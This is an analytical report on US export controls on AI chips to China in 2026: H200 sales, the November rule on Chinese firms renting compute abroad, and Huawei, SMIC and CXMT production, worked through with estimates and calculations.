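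That percentage depends heavily on the baseline. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so if 890,000 of them are an increase of more than 250%, the baseline must be below 356,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power China already has within its borders, so the baseline is more plausible as an estimate of new supply in 2026 than of China's whole stock. Even for new supply, it now looks low.

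| Baseline | H100-equivalents | Increase from 890,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by IAPS | under 356,000 | over 250% |
| Huawei's expected output in 2026, from Epoch AI | 880,000 | about 100% |
| Stock inside China, from ChinaTalk | 1.8 million | about 50% |
| Stock including chips rented abroad, from ChinaTalk | 2.8 million | about 30% |

An increase of 50% would still be very large for a single purchase, and the benefit for inference would be greater because of the H200's memory. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month. But Beijing has reportedly limited purchases to fewer than 200,000 chips, which would add at most 11% to the stock inside China.

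IAPS also says that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek about as much computing power as Colossus 2, then owned by xAI, had in March 2026. Epoch AI's later figures imply that Colossus 2 has since grown to nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so the same number of H200s would now give DeepSeek less than a quarter of its capacity.

The safeguards in the January rule are harder to defend. IAPS argues that once chips reach China, American exporters can't confirm where they are or who uses them, and can't make sure Chinese cloud companies screen their customers. It cites dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The rule relies largely on information the buyer gives the exporter. The laboratory test is much more reliable, but it only measures the chip's speed.

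### Taking capacity from better chips

Another objection is that the sales could leave American customers with fewer chips. IFP considers H200s that already exist separately from the rest of the question. Selling them leaves Americans with fewer chips only if at least one American customer would have bought them at the same price. The public evidence for this is weak. Nvidia had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, while its customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells. But cloud companies had rented out nearly all the H200s they had, and the rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. Some Americans might have bought more at $27,000, since online prices were between $30,000 and $34,000.

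The evidence is much stronger for new H200s. H200s and better chips both need advanced silicon wafers, HBM and packaging, and suppliers of all three were short of capacity in 2026. TSMC's chief executive said demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could make. The H200 uses an older process, but TSMC says its recent processes share 85% to 90% of their tools. When Nvidia stopped making H200s in March, it reportedly used the capacity for its new Vera Rubin chips, which is direct evidence that the two compete for capacity.

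IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, a Blackwell chip that uses the same type of memory stack. The H200 has six stacks and the B200 has eight, so:

100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000

But each B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so the United States temporarily loses about 1.7 units of processing performance (0.75 × 2.3) for every unit China gains.

This ratio assumes that memory makers can't increase their output of that type of HBM at all and that memory is the bottleneck in B200 production. If the bottleneck were packaging or something else, the loss could be larger or smaller. The direction of the result is more certain than its size because suppliers were short of every major input.

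By this ratio, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 could have delayed about 190,000 B200s. Most of the chips now in Hong Kong could have come from the earlier stock, for which the evidence of diversion is weak. The memory and factory capacity used to make a chip can't be recovered, whether or not Beijing lets the chip in, so blocking exports now would free capacity only if it stopped Nvidia from making more H200s. The only remaining question about the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is whether American customers want them.

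The argument also creates a legal difficulty for Washington, because the January rule requires exporters to certify that they are not diverting capacity from American customers. If IFP is right about new production, officials should refuse licences for most newly made H200s and allow sales mainly from the old stock.

### Whether the sales keep China dependent

Nvidia and its supporters reply that refusing to sell would help Huawei. They argue that selling keeps Chinese developers on CUDA and customers away from Huawei, so China gets some computing power now but relies on American technology for longer.

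Chinese companies still very much want Nvidia's chips. After more than a year of pressure from regulators, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. AsiaOne reports these as orders, so some may not be delivered. Companies that could easily switch to Huawei would be unlikely to order so many weaker American cards or pay three times last year's price for an H200 server.

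But these companies remained dependent on Nvidia even while it could sell them very little. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. If demand is still this strong, then existing chips, smuggled chips and years of CUDA code must be a large part of why developers stay with Nvidia. New H200 sales might prolong that dependence, but they are not the only thing sustaining it.

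The larger problem is that the argument assumes Washington decides the size of Huawei's market. Beijing can reserve customers for Huawei whether or not the United States offers to sell, and it did so with the H20 and then the H200. David Sacks, who had argued for the H20 sales, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Early in 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term but did not appear to be changing China's push for its own chips. It added that Beijing could approve imports selectively or make them conditional on buying Chinese chips.

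American officials also weakened their argument by stating it in public. Making a buyer dependent works best if the buyer doesn't worry about it, but Lutnick told Chinese leaders on television that dependence was the aim.

The dependence argument is strongest for training, where Beijing has been willing to make exceptions. Laboratories that train on H200s will keep using CUDA for their most difficult work, which could slow the improvement of Huawei's training software. But the chips Beijing lets in will also go where China's shortage is worst, to the companies best able to compete with American developers.

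## Chinese firms' use of chips abroad and the US rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries. They have long rented Nvidia chips this way, including faster models than the H200. By late 2026, overseas data centres supplied almost a third of their AI computing power. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence when a data centre abroad supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. Within days, one company had scrapped a large rental deal and others were warning that their next models would take longer to train.

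### Why renting was legal

US export rules cover goods, software and technology sent abroad or passed on to someone else there. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that the rules did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian company could therefore let a Chinese customer remotely use chips that it would have needed a licence to sell to that customer.

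The 2009 opinion came years before anyone trained a large language model. A company that rents chips to train a model never owns the chips, but it keeps the model it wanted them for.

Unlike renting, buying chips abroad required a US licence, because the 2023 revision of the chip rules covered sales to Chinese companies anywhere. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement elsewhere in the regulations. The requirement's status became unclear when the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule, but BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applied (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a US licence to buy even one H100, although it could rent thousands from a Malaysian firm without one.

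### How much Chinese companies rented

The best-documented arrangements are in Malaysia. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba's use at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) names the Malaysian company YTL as the data centre's owner.

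ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was due to get capacity at another Malaysian data centre, whose backers wanted to borrow $480 million to buy Nvidia chips. The loan would buy 12,000 B300s at about $40,000 each, equivalent to roughly 47,000 H100s. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, also supplied Chinese firms from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

Smaller developers also rented chips abroad. Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, arranged to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The United States has never allowed sales of these chips to China. The German news report *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (KIberblick, 2026) cites The Information as saying that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. In July, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reported allegations that Moonshot had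 used export-controlled Nvidia hardware for K3. That would not by itself have been illegal, because renting such hardware abroad was allowed at the time.

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, thinks about 30% of the AI compute Chinese companies can use comes from data centres abroad, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). If China has 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, as ChinaTalk estimated, a 30% share implies about 770,000 abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate was about a million, or 36% of the total. The two figures are close, given how little cloud companies disclose about their customers.

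Before the rule came out, IFP projected that Chinese firms' access to chips abroad would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase of 1.8 million is about twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. If IFP was right, the growth the rule prevents matters more than the capacity it takes away.

IFP supports strict controls, and its projection assumes that Chinese customers could have outbid others for very scarce chips. Reuters did report on 12 November that Chinese customers were scrambling for capacity overseas, though some may have been hurrying to sign contracts before a rule the industry had long expected.

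### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on 16 November, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is unusual for an export control. The week before publication, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

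The same affair had just led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two separate licence requirements. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order, but it covers ordinary AI chips.

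**Data centres with Chinese customers.** An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will give a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers indirect access, such as renting through an intermediary. BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

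Exporters also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for customers with no connection to China. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting colleagues. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

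"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

The H100 has the same TPP, so it takes the same number of H100s to reach the threshold. It takes far fewer of the newer chips, about 330 B200s or 195 B300s.

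A group of 760 H200s, which would draw about one megawatt, is small for training. It would take eight months to train the 70-billion-weight model that 10,000 H200s could train in 18 days. It would be more useful for inference, and at the rate IAPS estimated for DeepSeek, it could in theory serve about 6 million users a month.

According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to the combined total a data centre provides to such companies, so ten Chinese customers with 100 H200s each would together exceed it. The threshold also covers "linked data centers", sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. An operator therefore can't stay below it by dividing one large cluster among connected buildings.

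These examples show how the two requirements fit together. Each assumes that the data centre has no other Chinese customers.

| Example | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Thai company buys 100 H200s to serve Thai customers | Yes, because Thailand is one of the five countries |
| An American company installs 5,000 H200s in Johor for American customers | No, if the exporter meets the reporting requirements |
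| A Japanese data centre buys H200s and rents 500 to Tencent | No, because 500 is below the threshold |
| The same data centre rents 1,000 H200s to Tencent | Yes |
| An American company in Johor rents 1,000 H200s to Tencent | Yes, because the exemption covers only the five-country requirement |
| A Japanese data centre uses 1,000 H200s to run a Chinese retailer's product recommendations | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |

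BIS exempted recommender systems, which choose what shoppers or social media users see, because it doesn't consider them the same kind of threat to national security. ByteDance could benefit a great deal, since TikTok depends on one.

The data-centre requirement also applies to chips that have already left the United States. An operator that bought chips for local customers must get a licence before later giving Chinese companies more than the threshold. Data centres that already served Chinese companies at that level have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". A separate 30-day grace period covers certain shipments already on their way.

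The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the text.

US policy on buying and renting chips is now more consistent. Before November, ByteDance needed a licence to bring an H200 into China but not to use a much faster Blackwell in Malaysia. Both now usually require US permission if the quantity is large. Because review is case by case, the administration can still approve rentals, as it approved H200 sales, perhaps as part of a wider deal with Beijing. On the day BIS published the rule, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

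### First effects

Tencent and Alibaba both reported quarterly results that week, and their executives clearly distinguished inference from training. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said he saw no impact on the company's cloud business, which mostly runs finished models. He said a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could handle that work.

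Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that training the successor to the company's current Hunyuan model would now take longer. Executives want to reassure investors on such calls, so Lau's admission about training is stronger evidence than Mitchell's confidence about inference. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that Lau also expects the domestic supply chain to catch up.

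Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the rule would affect the next year's products and services. He suggested that cloud revenue growth could slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45%, then return to 50% or more by 2028. Alibaba kept its 2030 revenue target but warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres around the world (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Wu also said that Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models, but he doesn't expect their production to ramp up until 2027 or 2028.

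Moonshot has more to lose. It scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia the week BIS published the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-October price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, $150 million would rent about 2,200 of them for a year, or 11 times the new threshold. A longer contract would have covered fewer chips, but even a three-year deal would have been well above the threshold.

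People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the gap between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then not appear until mid-2027, according to KIberblick. Losing all access is close to a worst case, because Moonshot can still rent small amounts abroad without a licence, and its suppliers can apply for licences to provide more.

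These companies also face delays for reasons other than the chip rule. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but delayed it. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies making distillation much harder. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The source said the new rule could delay the release further, from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

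Suppliers and lenders reacted before BIS had enforced anything. Bankers stopped work on the $480 million loan for the data centre that would serve ByteDance. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

Ho expects Chinese companies to compete for the computing power available in China. He thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are in the best position because they invested early in their own data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from their rivals. The largest companies can also spend far more. Tencent's capital expenditure was $12.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, over six times as much as a year earlier.

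Beijing could make up much of the loss by letting in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which are equal to 60% of the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms were expected to be renting abroad at the end of 2026. While companies could rent freely, the government could hold those chips back with fairly little harm to developers like Moonshot. Holding them back now does much more harm, mainly to training, the one use for which Beijing has been willing to approve imports.

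### Whether BIS has the authority

For 17 years BIS told companies that cloud computing was outside its rules. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, arguing that "physical export controls" did not apply to it. Opponents of the new rule could cite BIS's earlier position and Lawler's bill as evidence that BIS needed a new law before issuing the rule.

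BIS can reply that the rule controls the chips, not the rental service. Licence requirements have long been able to depend on what a buyer will do with an item, and the new rule adds one more use. This argument is good for chips that exporters have yet to ship, but weaker for chips that have been in a Malaysian data centre since 2024 and will stay there. For those, BIS relies on the idea that a change in a chip's use can count as a new transfer, which is hard to apply to a data centre that has served the same Chinese customer all along.

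Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position on the legal status of earlier data centres "contestable", but this may not matter much in practice. BIS names future export restrictions as the penalty for operators who miss the 90-day deadline, and it could probably impose them without proving that past rentals broke the law. A data centre that can't buy Nvidia's next chips will soon lose customers, so few operators are likely to risk the restrictions over a legal argument.

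### Whether BIS can enforce it

An operator has to find out who its customers are, who owns them and whether they are renting on behalf of someone else. In an arrangement like Alibaba's in Johor, the owner of the building may know little about the work on the chips. The exemption for recommender systems makes checking harder, because the same chips can run a video recommender during the day and train a language model at night. BIS requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, but it has to rely heavily on what they report.

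Chinese companies could also rent below the threshold at many unconnected sites. This would work fairly well for inference but would be much less useful for training a leading model, which needs thousands of chips with fast links between them. Linking the sites that way would make them count as one. Chinese chips can already do much of the inference at home, so the shortage is worst for training, where renting in small quantities would help least.

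The suspended deliveries and the cancelled deal suggest that large companies will mostly comply. Banks, server makers and Nvidia have a lot to lose by ignoring US rules, and a big cluster needs all three. Nvidia's board has also set up a committee to oversee national security risks and export compliance.

### What the host countries want

Malaysia and its neighbours gain investment and rent from data centres, whoever the customers are. The rule could reduce that income, and it makes local companies wait for licences that American competitors in the same city don't need. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status for the country under US export rules, and may blacklist foreign companies that take part in evasion.

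Washington withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 after industry and US partners protested. The new rule targets far fewer countries, so it has a better chance of lasting. But the governments of the five countries it names have some reason to feel singled out, because a data centre in Japan can serve the same Chinese customers up to the same threshold and needs no licence to buy chips for other customers.

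BIS can answer that it is responding to a real risk of diversion and that American customers might replace Chinese ones. Asian data centres have already begun approaching US clients, according to The Business Times. The price of renting a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. This is a modest drop for a market that may have lost some of its largest customers, and it may also have other causes.

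The host governments seem to prefer cooperating with Washington to getting into a dispute with it. Malaysia decided to alert its data centres to companies on US blacklists, and Singapore has investigated Megaspeed. They would gain little by defending Chinese tenants if they lost their supply of chips as a result.

The rule also complicates the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan's proposal for offshore computing infrastructure. Large offshore projects for Chinese companies will now need US permission if they use American chips. Using Huawei chips instead would leave fewer for data centres in China.

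### Smuggling after the rule

Nobody can measure smuggling directly, so the true figure for 2025 could be quite different from Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 H100-equivalents. There is no comparable public estimate for 2026.

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly investigations move. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The following month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026 the two departments were still referring to criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

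Singapore's government says it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, enforcement depends partly on the state of trade talks, so a small number of cases is poor evidence that there is little smuggling.

The United States has closed off most legal rental, which gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips. A company that could rent Blackwells in Indonesia had little need to pay up to twice the normal price for smuggled ones at home. Prices inside China were already rising before the rule.

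But the rule also makes chips harder to divert. Exporters now need licences for the countries where BIS sees the highest risk, and some server makers have stopped delivering there. Smuggling would have to grow a lot to replace what Chinese firms have lost. At the 2025 rate, smugglers would need about two years to match the 1 million H100-equivalents IFP projected for the end of 2026. To match the growth IFP expected in 2027, they would have to move almost four times as many chips as in 2025.

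More companies will probably try to buy smuggled chips, but smuggling is unlikely to grow enough to replace the lost rented computing power. Beijing could make smuggled chips less tempting by releasing the H200s in Hong Kong, which amount to more than a year of smuggling at the 2025 rate.

### Bills in Congress

Lawler's bill on remote access has passed the House but is not yet law. The bill matters less now that BIS has issued its own rule, but it would settle most of the doubt about the bureau's authority. A later administration could also withdraw the rule as easily as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

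In mid-November 2026 senators were still considering several other proposals, according to ABC News. One would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. Such a review could have held up the H200 sales before Beijing did.

Another proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to prevent diversion. Tracking could do more against smuggling than the new rule, because the rule depends on what sellers and data centres know about their customers. It could also make Beijing less willing to let in American chips, since Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over fears that the H20 could be tracked.

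A third proposal would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Tencent and Alibaba are counting on those chipmakers to replace the computing power they can no longer rent, and the chipmakers still need foreign equipment to expand.

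## Making AI chips in China: Huawei, SMIC and CXMT

Chinese companies that lose access to American chips mostly turn to Huawei, which designs the Ascend series. SMIC manufactures most of the processors, and the memory company CXMT is starting to make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they need. Memory limits production the most. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could have built perhaps 200,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, while SMIC could have made enough processors for well over a million.

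### From wafer to finished chip

The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of HBM beside them. A chip factory makes the logic dies by building up circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across, then cutting the wafer up. A memory company makes the HBM by producing DRAM dies in much the same way, adding thousands of tiny vertical connections and stacking the dies. A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with dense copper wiring, and a mistake at this stage can ruin all ten good parts.

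Many 910Cs contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), Huawei obtained about 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out by about mid-2026, which would leave Huawei dependent on SMIC.

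### How SMIC works without EUV

SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. It uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. How fine a pattern a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. k₁ depends on the rest of the process and has a practical minimum of about 0.28. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, so they can print a half-pitch of about 40 nanometres, or lines 80 nanometres apart. A standard EUV machine, with 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, can print lines about 23 nanometres apart at the same k₁.

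The densest layers of a 7-nanometre-class chip have lines about 40 nanometres apart or less. (The "7" is a label for a generation of technology and doesn't measure anything on the chip.) SMIC therefore has to pattern those layers several times. It can split one pattern into several exposures, or it can coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line itself, leaving two lines of film in its place. Using the film method twice turns lines 80 nanometres apart into lines 20 nanometres apart.

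Each pass takes machine time and is another chance to misalign the pattern or introduce a defect. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and every pass spoils 1% of the dies. With one pass per layer, 90% of the dies survive, but four passes per layer reduce that to 67% and quadruple the work on those layers. SMIC doesn't publish its real figures, but in *是时候重估中芯国际了*, a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Eastland (2026) lists the high cost and thin margins of repeated patterning among investors' main worries about the company.

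Seven nanometres isn't a hard physical limit. Patel and colleagues say that the NXT:1980, an ASML machine China can still import, could probably go below it if someone were willing to pay for the slow throughput and low yield. But Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no denser than a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, and its next process should be only 20% denser.

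Large dies make the yield problem much worse. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. The table applies the defect rate implied by that yield to Huawei's AI dies, including those of its newer chip, the Ascend 950. The resulting yields are illustrative, since the true defect rate is unknown.

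| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | about 14 |

Each AI chip needs two dies, so a wafer would yield seven 910Cs or about 25 Ascend 950s. This is probably why Huawei made the dies of its newer chip so much smaller. It also helps explain why SMIC gave only a small part of its capacity to AI chips in 2025, since a wafer of phone processors was more profitable.

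### Counting dies and memory stacks

Since a 910C needs two dies and eight stacks, the scarcer of the two sets the output:

chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8)

Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. They also estimated that Samsung had shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the US announcing its memory controls and enforcing them, and that China had obtained 13 million foreign stacks in all. The number of chips these stacks allow depends heavily on packaging yield.

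| HBM stacks | No packaging losses | 80% yield | 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 250,000 chips | 200,000 | 175,000 |
| 7 million | 875,000 | 700,000 | about 610,000 |
| 13 million | 1.6 million | 1.3 million | 1.1 million |

Patel and colleagues put the number of chips at 1.6 million from the whole stockpile and 250,000 to 300,000 from CXMT's output. These figures allow for almost no packaging losses, whereas Epoch AI assumes a yield of 80%.

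Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres or better at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives a similar figure for 2025, nearly 50,000. Even at the poor yield in the earlier table, 20,000 wafers a month would produce about 3.4 million good dies a year, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Patel and colleagues assume much better yields, and calculate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if there had been enough memory for every advanced die.

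So the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact estimate of SMIC's yield. The Chinese government also seems to agree. In the 2025 trade talks, its officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### What Huawei makes in 2026

Patel and colleagues predicted that China would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI now expects about 1.5 million, nearly twice as many. It divides them by the memory they use:

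| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The number of chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000, is very close to what Patel and colleagues predicted. They were wrong about the alternative, the slower kind of memory found in phones and laptops. They mentioned that Huawei could use it but thought it unsuitable for leading models, and Huawei went on to use it for half of its output.

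The 950PR is designed for prefill, the phase in which a model reads the user's prompt and memory speed matters less. Its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C. Generating answers with a 70-gigabyte model, it could produce at most 23 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 57 for the 950DT. Operators therefore need both kinds of chip, and the kind for generating answers is the scarce one.

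Both versions of the 950 use the same logic dies and do about a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's H100. The 950 is slower than the 910C at 16-bit operations because its dies are smaller. Huawei gave up speed per chip to get more chips from each SMIC wafer, which makes sense because it can't buy a better manufacturing process.

Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is a bigger worry, because almost a third of its 2026 Ascend chips depend on that stockpile or on memory smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei will need CXMT to fill the gap.

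### CXMT's progress with HBM

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary DRAM, but it came late to HBM. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type that brought in most HBM revenue worldwide that spring. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers by late October, and that one source expected limited production to begin within two months. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix.

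A stack works only if every layer does, so small losses multiply. If all the losses came from an eight-layer stack, a 25% yield would mean that each layer succeeded 84% of the time, and SK Hynix's 70% yield would mean 96%. CXMT may therefore be closer to its rival in basic technique than the overall yields suggest, although raising the success rate of every layer from 84% to 96% takes memory companies years.

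Reuters also reports that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, in tests. That could be a problem for the 950DT, because the 96-gigabyte version has room for only four stacks. At HBM3's usual top speed, four stacks would supply 3.3 trillion bytes a second, below the 4 trillion in Huawei's specifications.

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks too high for 2026. Epoch assumes that a chip is finished five months after CXMT starts the memory wafer, so memory from a production line that starts up in November or December would reach customers in the spring of 2027. Huawei could still get near the figure if CXMT supplied an older type of HBM earlier in 2026.

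SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Using these estimates, Epoch AI calculates that Chinese HBM alone would support just under 1 million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips in 2028. This is only slightly more than Huawei's total for 2026, which includes chips with foreign or slower memory. But in an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents.

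Ordinary memory is also very profitable now. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan, more than seven times as much as a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. When CXMT moves wafers to HBM, most of the product fails, and it gives up ordinary DRAM that it could have sold during a worldwide shortage. It is going ahead with HBM anyway because Chinese AI chip designers can't get enough elsewhere. Their unofficial suppliers sometimes charge several times the normal price.

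### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's rivals

Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that SMIC's limited advanced capacity holds China back more immediately than any weakness in chip design. SMIC's results could seem to support this view, since its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and 97.3% in the third.

These percentages cover the whole company, though. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), a note from the Chinese broker Everbright, puts SMIC's total capacity at 1.117 million 200-millimetre wafers a month, equal in area to about 500,000 wafers of 300 millimetres. If 60,000 of the 300-millimetre wafers are for advanced chips, they make up roughly an eighth of the total. The note attributes much of the recent growth to power-management chips, specialised memory and controllers, which AI servers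 need but which don't require a 7-nanometre process. Eastland adds that SMIC doesn't disclose its revenue from AI chips.

Huawei's plans for 2026 also seem to fit within SMIC's capacity. At the illustrative yields used earlier and Epoch AI's 80% packaging yield, 1.5 million Ascends would take about 11,000 wafers a month. That would leave most of the 60,000 wafers for phone processors and other designers' chips, unless SMIC's yields are much worse or its advanced lines are smaller than analysts think.

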